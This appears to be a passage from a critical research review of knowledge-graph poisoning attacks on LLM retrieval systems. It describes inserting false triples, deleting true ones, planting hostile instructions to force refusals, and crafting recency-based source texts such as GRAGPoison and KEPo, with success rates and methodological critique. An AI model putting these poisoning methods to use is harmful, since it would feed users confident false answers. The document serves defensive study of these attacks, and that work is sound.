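A lower score doesn't tell you whether the system said what the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues considered the ordinary attack success rate too crude for systems that list several answers, and defined three measures of their own:

- Attack-oriented precision is the average share of a system's list that consists of target answers.
- Attack-oriented first-answer rate is the share of questions where the top answer is a target.
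- Attack-oriented reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the highest target answer, averaged over all questions, with 0 if none appears.

For the Bachelet question, these are 75%, 100% and 100%. The table below gives the results for the full test sets in percent. The last column is the loss of first-answer accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the previous table.

| System | Questions | Targets' share of the list | Target comes first | Reciprocal rank | Loss of first-answer accuracy |
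|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 49.7 | 42.8 | 56.3 | 31.2 |
| RoG | CWQ | 46.1 | 43.2 | 48.1 | 16.9 |
| GCR | WebQSP | 13.5 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| GCR | CWQ | 18.4 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 13.0 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 27.0 | 18.9 | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 30.3 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 7.6 |

RoG put a target answer first for more than two questions in five. For the other systems the rate was between 14% and 29%.

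Zhao and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the attack, and not the models' own tendency to make things up, caused most of the damage, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG put a target answer first for 29% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by less than 8 points. Most of those replies probably concern questions it was already getting wrong, so the attack may have replaced one mistake with another. SubgraphRAG might also have made some of the same mistakes without the attack, because GPT-4 chose the targets for being plausible and confusing, as language models' errors tend to be. Measuring how often each system names a target answer on the unaltered graph would settle this, but the published table of these measures doesn't include that figure.

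This would also explain why GCR and SubgraphRAG lose less accuracy on CWQ than on WebQSP but name more target answers on CWQ, a result Zhao and colleagues call interesting. Both systems already give more wrong answers on CWQ before the attack, so more of the target answers can replace wrong answers, which doesn't lower accuracy.

The attacker also gets credit for any of five answers. In the Bachelet example, an attacker who wanted the system to say Italian would have succeeded, but one who wanted Portuguese would have failed. Most attackers presumably want one particular false answer. PoisonedRAG, the passage attack by Zou and colleagues, has one target answer per question, so its success rates above 90% aren't comparable with RoG's 43%.

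Zhao and colleagues also don't report checking that the target answers are false. They rely on GPT-4 to avoid the correct answer, which should usually work when there is one well-known answer. It is riskier for the 12% of WebQSP questions with ten or more correct answers, because an answer GPT-4 offers as plausible but wrong can easily be one of them. A correct answer that GPT-4 listed by mistake would count as a success for the attacker.

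### How much of this would happen outside the benchmark

RoG's results need the most caution because the attack uses the same planning model as the system, which gives the attacker the best possible guess at the paths RoG will follow. The three other systems better show what happens when the attacker doesn't know the planner. Their F1 on WebQSP fell by between 10% and 25% of its original value, compared with 46% for RoG. But Zhao and colleagues report that SubgraphRAG, like RoG, retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, so the shared model may explain less of the gap than the way each system writes its answer. Repeating the attack on RoG with paths from an unrelated model would be a simple test of this.

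A system could still retrieve 20 false triples from a graph of 126 million, because the attack builds its chains outward from the topic entity. Any extract around that entity would include at least the first hop of each chain, and a program that follows a fixed relation path would find the same false chains in the whole of Freebase. Systems that rank triples by similarity might do better on the full graph than on the prepared extracts if the additional triples displace planted ones, or worse if they displace true ones.

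Each question has its own extract of the graph, so a false triple planted for one question never affects another. On a live graph, a triple that makes Dutch an official language of Chile would reach everyone who asks about Chile. The attack would do more damage, but people would also have far more chances to notice it. Zhao and colleagues call their attack stealthy, but they didn't test whether a detection program or human editors would notice it, and an editor who looked at Chile's entry would see the error within seconds.

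The models are also old. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and RoG's model is a tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Their age has little effect on whether the false triples are retrieved, but it might affect how the models use them.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gives three conditions an experiment must meet to establish how serious graph poisoning is: the false triples should conflict with the correct answer, the researchers should specify who can write to the graph, and the true evidence should stay in place. *RAG Safety* meets the third condition fully and the second well enough, but it meets the first only partly, because many of its false triples lengthen a list of answers without contradicting anything. An attack on facts that can have only one value, such as a date of birth, would force the model to choose between the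 true triple and the false one. The benchmarks contain some questions about such facts, but Zhao and colleagues don't report those results separately.

### Deleting true triples

Pokharel and colleagues tested LoSA, an attack that deletes true triples, on MST5, a system that answers with whatever its database query returns. The attacker runs the query to get the correct answer, then collects the triples that contain this answer and use a relation from the query. They delete a few of these triples and run the query again. The attack succeeds if the system returns a different answer, but not if it returns an empty reply.

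The experiment used the 208 of 486 questions that had usable queries and an entity as the answer. With seven deletions per question, the answer changed for 33.3% of the questions on DBpedia, a graph that a program extracts from Wikipedia, and for 11.4% on Wikidata. Counting empty replies as well raises the figures to about 70% and 60%. So in most cases the system either stopped answering or still answered correctly. Allowing more than seven deletions made the attack less successful because more replies were empty.

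The success rate on Wikidata was 9.8% with three deletions, 5.6% with five and 11.4% with seven. These rates correspond to roughly 20, 12 and 24 successes on 208 questions, so most of the variation could be chance. The gap between the two graphs is more reliable, since it appears at every number of deletions. Pokharel and colleagues attribute it mainly to Wikidata's redundancy, which leaves other routes to the answer when some triples are deleted.

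The paper's definition of success is awkward because it seems to count a true but incomplete answer as a successful attack. In the question about the daughter of the person who discovered radium, the expected answer is Irène Joliot-Curie, but Marie Curie had a second daughter, Ève. If the graph lists both and the attacker deletes the triple for Irène, the system returns Ève.

The attack worked best on questions that compare or rank things, combine several conditions or go through an indirect relation. Pokharel and colleagues see this as a weakness in the system's ability to reason, but there is a simpler explanation for at least the ranking questions. If you delete the entry for the longest river, a query for the longest river runs correctly on the remaining facts and returns the second longest.

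An attacker who can only delete has little control over what the system answers instead. The deletions barely affected other questions, with F1 on the wider question set still at 0.98, so removing one fact this way is hard to notice. The attacker also needs the correct answer to start with, which Zhao and colleagues' attacker doesn't have.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) compares deleting random triples with deleting bridge triples, which connect separate pieces of evidence. On HotpotQA, deleting bridges reduced answer quality more than deleting the same share of triples at random, although the attack also changed the wording of the questions. *ARIA* (2026) describes a materials-science system that uses weaker evidence when a direct link is missing. Randomly deleting 80% of the graph's edges lowered its score only from 0.753 to 0.662. Of the kinds of corruption tested, reversing a relation, such as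 changing "enables" to "inhibits", did the most damage because the system then gave confident wrong answers. The test involved noise, not an attacker, but it supports the idea that a false fact is worse than a missing one, at least for a system that, unlike MST5, has other evidence to fall back on.

### Planting text to steer the model

G-Retriever looked fairly robust in the results above, where its F1 fell by only 12%. *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacked it under much looser rules and got a very different result.

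Zhao and colleagues guessed that G-Retriever is harder to control because its generator receives a summary vector as well as text. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar idea with ten questions about Cornell University. They attached a hostile instruction to the university's description in the graph, and G-Retriever still answered correctly. When they replaced the vector with zeros or random numbers but kept the hostile text, the model followed the instruction and refused to answer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the vector keeps the model's attention on the question.

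Their attack therefore targets the summary vector. They record the model's internal state when it refuses a request. They then adjust the numerical representations of some planted nodes until the vector pushes the model toward that state, and search for ordinary-looking words that produce nearly the same numbers. The attacker adds up to 15 nodes around one chosen entity, each with up to 50 tokens of this text. The attacker has to know the retriever, the language model, and the program that computes the vector. Lyu and colleagues present this as a worst case and don't claim that real systems expose this much.

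The tests covered four entities, with 300 questions each and Llama 2 as the generator. When the attack aimed to force refusals, G-Retriever refused to answer in 93% to 100% of cases. When it aimed for irrelevant answers, it succeeded in 88% to 100%. A plain hostile instruction in the text produced no refusals, but it produced irrelevant answers in 33% to 62% of cases. On GNP, a second system that uses a summary vector, the same instruction produced irrelevant answers in 67% to 87% of cases, compared with 80% to 91% for the full attack. The vector therefore offers much less protection against irrelevant answers than against forced refusals.

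Irrelevant answers are also harder to define. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the reply contained a target phrase or a typical refusal, but an attack meant to produce irrelevant answers has no fixed target phrase. G-Retriever got only 55% to 73% of ordinary questions right, so some of the supposed successes may be its usual mistakes.

Lyu and colleagues also say that systems that give the model only text, including RoG and Think-on-Graph, are highly vulnerable to hostile instructions in a graph. That may well be true, but their evidence comes from the same ten questions about one university.

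G-Retriever did well in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but their attacker couldn't add new nodes or free text and knew nothing about the vector. The attack by Lyu and colleagues is a reason not to read too much into that result. It made G-Retriever refuse to answer or go off topic, but it doesn't show that G-Retriever will answer with a false fact. The planted triples were meant to make it give a chosen false answer, and they put one first for 15% of the questions.

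## Writing false relations into a graph through its source texts

An attacker who can't edit the graph has to get the extraction model to write the false relation into it. Since 2025, several groups have designed texts for this purpose. For an attack to work, the extraction model must extract a clear relation from the text, the system must attach it to an entity already in the graph, and the result must rank high enough to reach the generator.

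### One relation behind several questions

GRAGPoison, Liang and colleagues' attack on GraphRAG, exploits the fact that different questions often depend on the same relation. In their example, the question of how to mitigate Stuxnet depends on the relation between Stuxnet and DLL injection, and other questions about Stuxnet would too. An attacker could add a text that leads the extraction model to record a competing relation, that Stuxnet uses keylogging (recording what someone types).

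| Question | Answer through the true relation | Answer through the false relation |
|---|---|---|
| How can a company block Stuxnet? | Measures against DLL injection | Measures against keylogging |
| How can it detect Stuxnet? | Signs of DLL injection | Signs of keylogging |
| Which other malware uses the same technique? | Malware that uses DLL injection | Malware that uses keylogging |

One false relation can make all three answers wrong. The graph may already hold accurate information about keylogging, so the attacker may not need to invent the rest of each answer. The answers would then be mostly true statements about the wrong technique.

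To attack many questions with little text, the attacker looks for relations that many of them share. If R_i is the set of relations that question i depends on, the attacker wants a small set S that contains at least one relation from each:

S ∩ R_i ≠ ∅ for every i

An attacker can target all three Stuxnet questions with one false relation, but needs a separate relation for each question when the questions have nothing in common. Liang and colleagues assume a black-box setting, so the attacker has to infer the shared relations without seeing the graph.

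The attacker then adds relations that support the false one, which gives the false entity more connections and raises its rank in retrieval. Finally, a language model writes all these relations into a coherent narrative that presents the false relation as more recent than the true one.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on GraphRAG, LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG (a compact version of GraphRAG) and report success rates of up to 98%. Their main comparison counts any wrong answer as a success, so it is a better guide to how well the attack would work for someone who only wants to mislead people about Stuxnet than for someone who wants a particular false answer.

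The supporting relations added 40% to 60% to the success rate. Within the narrative, the claim of recency mattered most, and leaving it out lowered success by 18.3% on average. A competing relation on its own is therefore a much weaker attack than the full version, even though it contains the same false fact.

*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) applies a similar one-to-many idea to schema-level entities, which some GraphRAG systems add as a layer above the individual facts to organise them. The paper reports high success rates from very small changes, because altering one schema-level entity affects many others. It also argues that current systems rely on this layer without checking it when they answer.

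*ShadowMerge* (2026) studies agents that store memories in a graph. The attacker can't add documents or edit the graph, only get the agent to save ordinary memories. For comparison, the study adapts GRAGPoison to this setting, using one memory to state the false relation and up to three to support it. It criticises the adapted attack for leaving some important steps to chance, such as whether the system merges the new memory with the existing entity and whether the false relation survives retrieval. These steps can also fail when an attacker plants documents.

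### A comparison on building regulations

Researchers have mostly tested attacks on passages and attacks on graphs with different systems and scoring rules, so it is hard to say which work better. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, provides the most direct comparison, a pre-registered test of both kinds of attack on a single LightRAG system. The test's 150 questions are about official UK building guidance, and a typical answer is a number, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

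The attacker wanted the system to answer each question with a false value. One attack followed PoisonedRAG and joined the question to a false provision. The other followed GRAGPoison, left out the question, and added a rival relation about where a rule applies. Both used five passages per question. An attack counted as a success only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the false value, left out every correct value, and wasn't a refusal.

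The passage attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack on 22, the opposite of what He had predicted, though the gap could be due to chance. The graph attack couldn't be built for seven questions, and these counted as failures, but they don't explain the whole difference. LightRAG also gave the model passages from the source texts, so the model could read the false provision even if it hadn't been extracted into the graph.

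The thesis left recency out of the graph attack to make the comparison with the passage attack cleaner. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, recency had been the part of the narrative that mattered most. The result is therefore evidence that a competing relation alone doesn't beat an ordinary planted passage, at least on this system, but it isn't a test of the full GRAGPoison attack.

A smaller experiment in the thesis relied on recency alone. He wrote false notices claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed a value, and tested three of them on two collections, one of which also contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers repeated the false notice. The scoring rule still counted many of them as correct because it only checked whether the right value appeared. Three notices are too few for a reliable success rate, but an engineer who reads that a value has just been changed may well follow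 the new one.

The thesis also shows that a good deal of a document's wording can survive graph building in LightRAG. In one experiment, a filter withheld the passages of a genuine amendment from the model. The wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases that He could check, because LightRAG had copied it into its descriptions of entities and relations. Planted texts reached the model by the same route.

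### A false fact dated after the true one

The attack in KEPo, by Chen and colleagues, relies mainly on recency. The attacker can add texts to sources that the system is likely to index, such as public web pages, and can ask the system questions, but can't see its graph or models. The attacker first asks the target question and notes the answer, then uses a language model to work out the facts behind that answer and the date they belong to.

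The planted text presents the false fact as the latest in a series of changes. For a question about which currency France uses, the text would start with the franc, move on to the euro, and end with a recent return to the franc, using invented events and sources to link these stages. It never denies that France adopted the euro. Chen and colleagues date the false event to the day of the attack so that it is more recent than anything the system already has.

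Including the true fact should help the system merge the text's entities with those from genuine documents. The false event is then connected to true information instead of forming a small, separate cluster. When the generator receives both currencies, the dates also support choosing the false one.

Chen and colleagues explain this with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X. With |Y| for the number of tokens in Y, it is

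C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Suppose a false fact has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. If 20 tokens of invented history come before it, each with a probability of 1/4, and they make the false fact almost certain, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 2. Chen and colleagues argue that a less surprising text fits better with what is already in the graph.

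Some of the drop in perplexity comes from averaging over a longer text, which makes the calculation less convincing. If each token of the invented history were as unlikely as the false fact, at 1/16, the perplexity would still fall from 16 to 4. GraphRAG also doesn't use perplexity to rank entities or communities. The formula describes how probable a smooth story is under a language model, but whether such a story works has to be judged from the experiments.

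They used the three datasets and the strict GPT-4o judge described earlier. Averaged over the datasets, the attack success rates were:

| System | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
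| HippoRAG 2 | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

KEPo did best on every graph system, while all three attacks did equally well on ordinary passages. KEPo still leads if you count only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. On GraphRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63% of those questions, CorruptRAG on 52% and GRAGPoison on 49%.

More surprisingly, GRAGPoison did no better on average than CorruptRAG, which wasn't designed for graphs. But GRAGPoison's success rate varied widely between datasets. On MuSiQue, it succeeded on 80% of questions with GraphRAG's local search, not far below the 89% that Liang and colleagues reported on the same dataset. On the cancer questions, it succeeded on only 29%. Scoring each question separately also leaves out GRAGPoison's main advantage, which is that one false relation can be used to attack several questions.

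KEPo's lead over GRAGPoison also depends on the dataset. On the cancer questions it reached 63% with GraphRAG's local search, more than twice GRAGPoison's rate. On MuSiQue it was only three points ahead, and with LightRAG's local search it was slightly behind. A recent reversal may be more believable in the cancer questions because medical guidelines change as new evidence comes in.

KEPo also reached 70% on the questions about old fiction, where the answers don't change. I would expect the method to work less well for facts that can't change, such as where a film was shot, so the attack's success may depend more on how the text joins the graph than on how plausible the change is.

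With GraphRAG's global search, KEPo succeeded on over 40% of the fiction and cancer questions but on only 10% of the MuSiQue questions, where it did no better than CorruptRAG. Chen and colleagues argue that KEPo does well in global search because it links the false fact to genuine communities, but this doesn't explain the MuSiQue result. MuSiQue's texts cover many unrelated subjects, so perhaps there was often no large community for the false fact to join.

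The strongest evidence for the method comes from removing parts of the story. On the fiction questions with LightRAG's local search, the full attack succeeded 63.3% of the time. The rate fell to 45.4% without the link from the earlier state to the true fact, and to 46.5% without the link from the true fact to the false one. With neither link it was 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's. Text length could explain some of the drop, because removing a link presumably shortens the text, and Chen and colleagues also found that success rises quickly as planted texts grow to about 100 words.

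They also tried an extension for attackers with several targets, in which invented relations connect the planted texts. These connections are meant to create a larger false community that ranks higher, but the extension added only one or two percentage points on average.

The choice of models affected the success rate less than the story did. Chen and colleagues replaced LightRAG's generator with versions of Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama, and the success rate varied by less than five points within each dataset and search mode. When they used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write the planted texts, the success rate was two to three points lower than with GPT-4o in local search and five to nine points lower in global search.

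### Rewriting a few words to change one answer

GRAGPoison and KEPo add texts. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, instead change words in the system's existing trusted sources, such as a Wikipedia article. They describe a targeted attack on a particular answer and a universal attack meant to damage the whole graph. Neither attack affects the graph until the system processes the edited text again.

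For the targeted attack, the attacker chooses an entity from the question and looks for the community in which changing that entity would have the most effect. With D for the number of the entity's connections, C for how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and L for the length of the community's summary, each community gets the score

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

An entity with seven connections counts twice as much as one with three. Summary length matters much less because of the logarithm, so a summary ten times as long may lower the score by only a third. The formula therefore mostly selects communities where the entity is central.

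The attacker then finds the passages about the entity and its direct neighbours and ranks them by importance in the graph, similarity to the question and emotional tone. A language model rewrites the highest-ranked passages, changing facts or tone while keeping the style. When GraphRAG rebuilds the graph, the false version has replaced the original passage in the document, so the two no longer compete.

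Wen and colleagues tested this on GraphRAG with *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles, using 20 to 30 questions for each text. A language model judged whether the answers matched what the attacker intended.

| Source text | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG | Fewest words changed | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
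| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

PoisonedRAG's success rate here is higher than the 40% that Chen and colleagues measured with GraphRAG's local search. Each graph came from a single document, so a false relation had little else to compete with. The targeted attack might also be harder in a large collection, where other documents would still state the original fact.

The headline figure of 48 changed words is the minimum for *The Little Prince*, and the average was about three times as high. Wen and colleagues give the book's length as 94,496 words, but it has fewer than 20,000 in English, so this looks like a count of characters. If the edits are counted in words, the share of the book that changed would still be small, but at least five times the share reported in the paper.

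Rewriting only the highest-ranked passage succeeded 55.8% of the time. Rewriting two passages raised this to 81.3% and three to 91.2%, but rewriting more hardly helped. Choosing passages only by their importance in the graph reached 65.3%, so the other two signals are also useful. Wen and colleagues conclude that giving the graph extra weight works better than weighting all three signals equally, but the difference was 91.2% against 89.8%, which may come from a single question.

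It is unclear how an outside attacker would do all this. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the finished graph, yet the score uses the graph's communities and their summaries. An attacker with the source text could build a copy of the graph, but another extraction model might divide it into different communities. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they thought it required full access to the database.

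### Breaking true connections

The universal attack by Wen and colleagues targets the cues the extraction model uses to recognize that two phrases refer to the same thing, rather than trying to plant a particular false fact. In a text about the discovery of radium, for example, one passage may name Marie Curie and the next refer to her only as "she". If someone replaces the pronoun with a vaguer phrase, a human reader may still follow, but the extraction model may create a second entity for an unnamed scientist. The discovery is then linked to that entity, and a question that starts from Marie Curie no longer leads to radium.

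Many small breaks of this kind can split one well-connected entity into several poorly connected ones. Unlike the targeted attacker, this one has no particular question in mind and needs to know only that the system builds a graph from text. A language model generates small rewrites of each passage and scores them by how much they change the extracted entities and relations.

Wen and colleagues say that the score also favours rewrites that stay close to the original meaning, but the formula in their paper does the opposite. It adds (1 − S) to the score, where S is the similarity between the original and rewritten passages, so less similar rewrites score higher. This may be a misprint, but someone who followed the published formula would produce less subtle edits than the paper describes.

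Changing 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to what the words referred to, lowered both systems only to 85%. This suggests that the choice of words matters and that reprocessing an edited text isn't enough to cause the larger drops.

All of these accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 questions. If so, GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10. A drop that large is hard to dismiss as chance, but the true accuracy after the attack could easily be 30% or 70%.

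The measured damage to the graph is harder to interpret. After the attack, GraphRAG's graph of the article had about as many entities and relations as before, but it kept only 28% of the original relations. LightRAG's kept 14%. Language models often extract or name things differently when they process the same text twice. Wen and colleagues don't report how much of the graph would survive a second run on the unaltered article, so you can't tell how much of the change came from the 60 edited words.

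*LogicPoison*, a 2026 ACL paper, also attacks connections, but by swapping entities of the same type. Suppose a collection says that one film was shot in Massachusetts and another in Yorkshire. If the attacker swaps the two places, both sentences still read naturally, and both places are still plausible filming locations. But a chain that starts from the first film now leads to England. The attacker hasn't written anything about the country where the film was shot, so a search for the false claim that it was shot in England would find nothing.

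*GraphRAG-LTM* tested broken connections together with questions that the attacker had altered. Cutting bridge triples consistently made the system retrieve fewer of the facts it needed than when the question alone was altered, but this doesn't show how much harm the cuts would do by themselves. The attacks also worked with other ways of selecting evidence from the same graph, including one based on communities. However, the attacker cut triples in the finished graph, and someone who can only edit texts has less control over which connections disappear.

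These attacks also differ in how much a better extraction model would help against them. Such a model might still link the vague phrase in a passage about radium to Marie Curie, which would weaken the universal attack by Wen and colleagues. GRAGPoison's competing relation, KEPo's false sequence of events and LogicPoison's swapped places are clearly written, so a better model would probably copy them into the graph more accurately.

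## Whether the model rejects false triples it has been shown

A planted triple does no harm if the language model that writes the answer ignores it. A model that has learned where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed could recognise that a triple placing the town in England is wrong. Zhao and colleagues similarly think a model may use what it knows to filter out false content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models relied on memory for well-known facts and followed the evidence when they were less confident. If so, models should be best at rejecting false triples about well-known facts and should hardly ever reject those about obscure ones.

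The opposing view is that this filter is unreliable because developers tune or instruct the model to answer from the graph. *TruthfulRAG* (2025), for example, presents a method that makes models follow external knowledge so that that knowledge can correct errors in their memory. A system built this way will follow false triples as well as true ones.

### From the evidence to the answer

Zhao and colleagues measured how often RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved a planted triple, and how often the reply then contained a target answer. The retrievers returned at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the models accepted them less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a target answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a planted triple.

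When a reply included target answers, they usually made up much of it. Targets appeared in roughly 45% of SubgraphRAG's replies on CWQ (half of 90%) and made up 30% of the average list across all replies, so they accounted for about two thirds of the average list that contained any. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models either reject false content completely or let it dominate. Short lists explain part of this pattern, because most CWQ questions have one correct answer and a reply with a single name is either all target or free of targets.

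The other half of the cases don't show that the model recognised a false fact. The attack only adds triples, so the true ones could still be in the evidence, and the model may have preferred them because they matched the question better. When asked about Chile's languages, for example, RoG left out Portuguese and Dutch but accepted Italian, although knowledge of Chile gives little reason to treat them so differently.

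### Six models in the same system

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of model matters by having six models write RoG's answers from the same retrieved chains, with nearly the same prompt. The scores below are percentages on WebQSP before and after the attack. Each loss is a share of the score before the attack.

| Model | F1 | F1 lost | First answer | First answer lost | Exact match |
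|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 22.8 | 44% | 46.6 → 26.8 | 42% | 7.5 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 → 32.0 | 41% | 32.5 → 27.7 | 15% | 26.8 → 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5 → 36.2 | 36% | 64.1 → 35.8 | 44% | 31.0 → 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 → 37.3 | 39% | 61.4 → 32.5 | 47% | 41.3 → 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 → 33.0 | 43% | 67.0 → 37.7 | 44% | 41.9 → 11.8 |
| RoG's tuned model | 70.3 → 38.1 | 46% | 79.6 → 48.5 | 39% | 45.8 → 8.9 |

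The tuned model did best on the unaltered graph and lost the largest share of its F1 after the attack. Zhao and colleagues infer that models which reason better over graphs are also more sensitive to false facts in them. The table gives only weak support for this, because the tuned model's relative loss was less than two points larger than that of the untuned Llama 2, which had the lowest F1 before the attack. Zhao and colleagues also describe the differences in robustness as marginal.

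The tuned model's first-answer score fell by a smaller percentage than that of every other model except Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 result is doubtful because, even on the unaltered graph, its first-answer score was far below its F1, which suggests a problem with how it formatted its lists. Under attack, RoG still had the best F1 and first-answer scores with the tuned model, although DeepSeek-V3 got more lists exactly right.

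I am more surprised that the larger models' knowledge seems to have helped so little. GPT-4 presumably knows far more than the small Llama model that RoG's developers tuned, yet it lost 39% of its F1 and almost half of its first-answer accuracy. The instructions may be partly responsible. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) also builds on RoG, and its prompt asks the model to answer from the reasoning paths and list all possible answers. If Zhao and colleagues used similar wording, a model that followed it would probably list the false answers along with the true ones.

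The newest of the six models, this version of DeepSeek-V3, is from March 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about how current models would handle the same chains.

### A separate model to choose the answer

Zhao and colleagues credit GCR's robustness to the separate general model that makes its final choice. But when they had GPT-3.5-turbo write RoG's answers, RoG still lost 36% of its F1 on WebQSP, while GCR, which used the same model to choose, lost only 10%. Most of GCR's advantage must therefore come from something other than using a general model for the final step.

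One likely cause is which chains reach the final model. RoG puts every planted chain that completes a planned path straight into the prompt, while GCR passes on only ten chains, so a false one may be left out. GCR's small model may also rely on its own knowledge when generating these chains and give an unlikely ending a low probability, which would give GCR two chances to reject a false triple.

But Zhao and colleagues counted the planted triples at each stage only for RoG and SubgraphRAG, so it isn't clear how many reached GCR's second model. Feeding GCR's ten chains to RoG's tuned model would help separate the effect of a shorter list from the effect of using a second model.

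### When the graph contains only the false answer

Because the insertion attack leaves the true triples in place, it can't show what a model does when the graph contains only a false answer. Pham and colleagues test this with the five versions of the graph that GRACE supplies for each question. The first is intact. The second lacks a link the answer depends on, the third adds entities of the same type as the answer, and the fourth adds entities with many connections. The fifth replaces the true answer with a false one, as in the earlier French franc example.

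All five versions have the same four answer options: the true answer, the false one from the fifth version, "insufficient information", and another wrong answer. The true answer earns the point for the intact graph and the two with added entities, "insufficient information" earns it when the link is missing, and the false answer earns it when it has replaced the true one in the graph.

Pham and colleagues use false facts to test whether a system relies on the graph it receives. If a model answers "euro" when the graph has "franc", it has answered from memory. GRACE counts this as a failure, though someone worried about planted triples would count it as a success.

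The table gives the percentage of questions that earned the point. In the two rows with a gate, a small classifier decides from the question alone whether the system should retrieve anything. RAPTOR is a retrieval method that organises evidence into a tree of summaries.

| System | Intact graph | False answer in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieves | 60.9 | 42.4 |
| Gate, retrieves for 88% of questions | 62.3 | 43.8 |
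| Gate, retrieves for 32% of questions | 59.5 | 32.7 |
| RAPTOR | 62.2 | 40.5 |

The system that always retrieves chose the false answer for 42.4% of the questions, whereas it chose the true answer for 60.9% on the intact graph. The drop suggests that the model's memory has some influence. But memory can also raise the score on the intact graph, where it often agrees with the evidence, so the gap of 18.5 points probably overstates how often the model resisted a false fact. The other 57.6% of replies include "insufficient information", the other wrong answer and failed replies, so they can't all be counted as true.

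The gate that seldom retrieves gives a clearer result. It withheld the graph from the model on 68% of the questions, so a false triple couldn't affect those answers. This lowered the score by only 1.4 points on the intact graph but by almost 10 points when the graph contained the false answer. GRACE treats the larger drop as a weakness because the gate hides the graph just when it should override a strong memory, but the same behaviour protects the user if the graph is wrong.

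Answering from memory is probably easier in GRACE than in ordinary use, because the true answer is always among the options and the model only has to recognise it. The main results also come from one generator, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from questions about one graph, Wikidata.

### Models that know the answer but don't give it

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026), two of the researchers behind GRACE, ran a later version that is closer to the question of poisoning. They had models write their own answers and compared these with the truth instead of the graph. They also asked the questions without any graph to find out which answers each model already knew.

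Models that knew the answer seldom gave it when the graph supplied a false one, even though their instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right in 8.2% of these cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 12.0%. Ordinary text can have a similar effect. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models that answered from misleading passages repeated the planted name 59.6% of the time and used their memory to resist it 4.3% of the time.

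A false graph can also make a model decline to answer instead of giving the attacker's answer. Of the 267 questions that Llama knew and that came with a false graph, it answered about 20% wrongly and about 12% correctly, and declined to answer the remaining two thirds or so. In most of these cases, an attacker would have stopped the system from working but failed to spread a false claim. Qwen seems to have declined less often. On Qwen, the methods that mainly followed the graph or left the choice to the model gave wrong answers to at least 57% of all questions with a false graph.

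The models still had knowledge they weren't using. Pham and Tran had them write notes that confirmed, contradicted or added to the retrieved facts before answering. Each model did this six times, because its notes tend to be more consistent when it knows something than when it is guessing. A small trained program then gave each note a confidence level. With these notes, Qwen correctly answered 67.0% of the questions it knew despite the false graph, up from 8.2%, and Llama answered 32.2%. A model's parametric knowledge can therefore help filter out false facts, but a model that simply reads the evidence and answers makes little use of it.

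Guo and colleagues found that a graph can also override a model's correct answers when no attacker has altered the graph. They compared a tuned Llama 2 model's answers with and without an ordinary graph. The graph improved about 46% of the answers and made 17% worse.

They also had the model answer without a graph and kept only its most confident answers. The share of WebQSP questions with at least one correct answer rose from 66% to 84%. Deleting answers can't add a correct one, so the higher figure presumably excludes questions left with no answers. The increase still suggests that the model's confidence can help identify what it knows.

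Instructions can almost completely stop a model from using its own knowledge. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions. When each question came with facts for a different question, the models scored an F1 of 0.231 if they could use their own knowledge and 0.005 if the prompt restricted them to the supplied facts. The restricted models mostly declined to answer.

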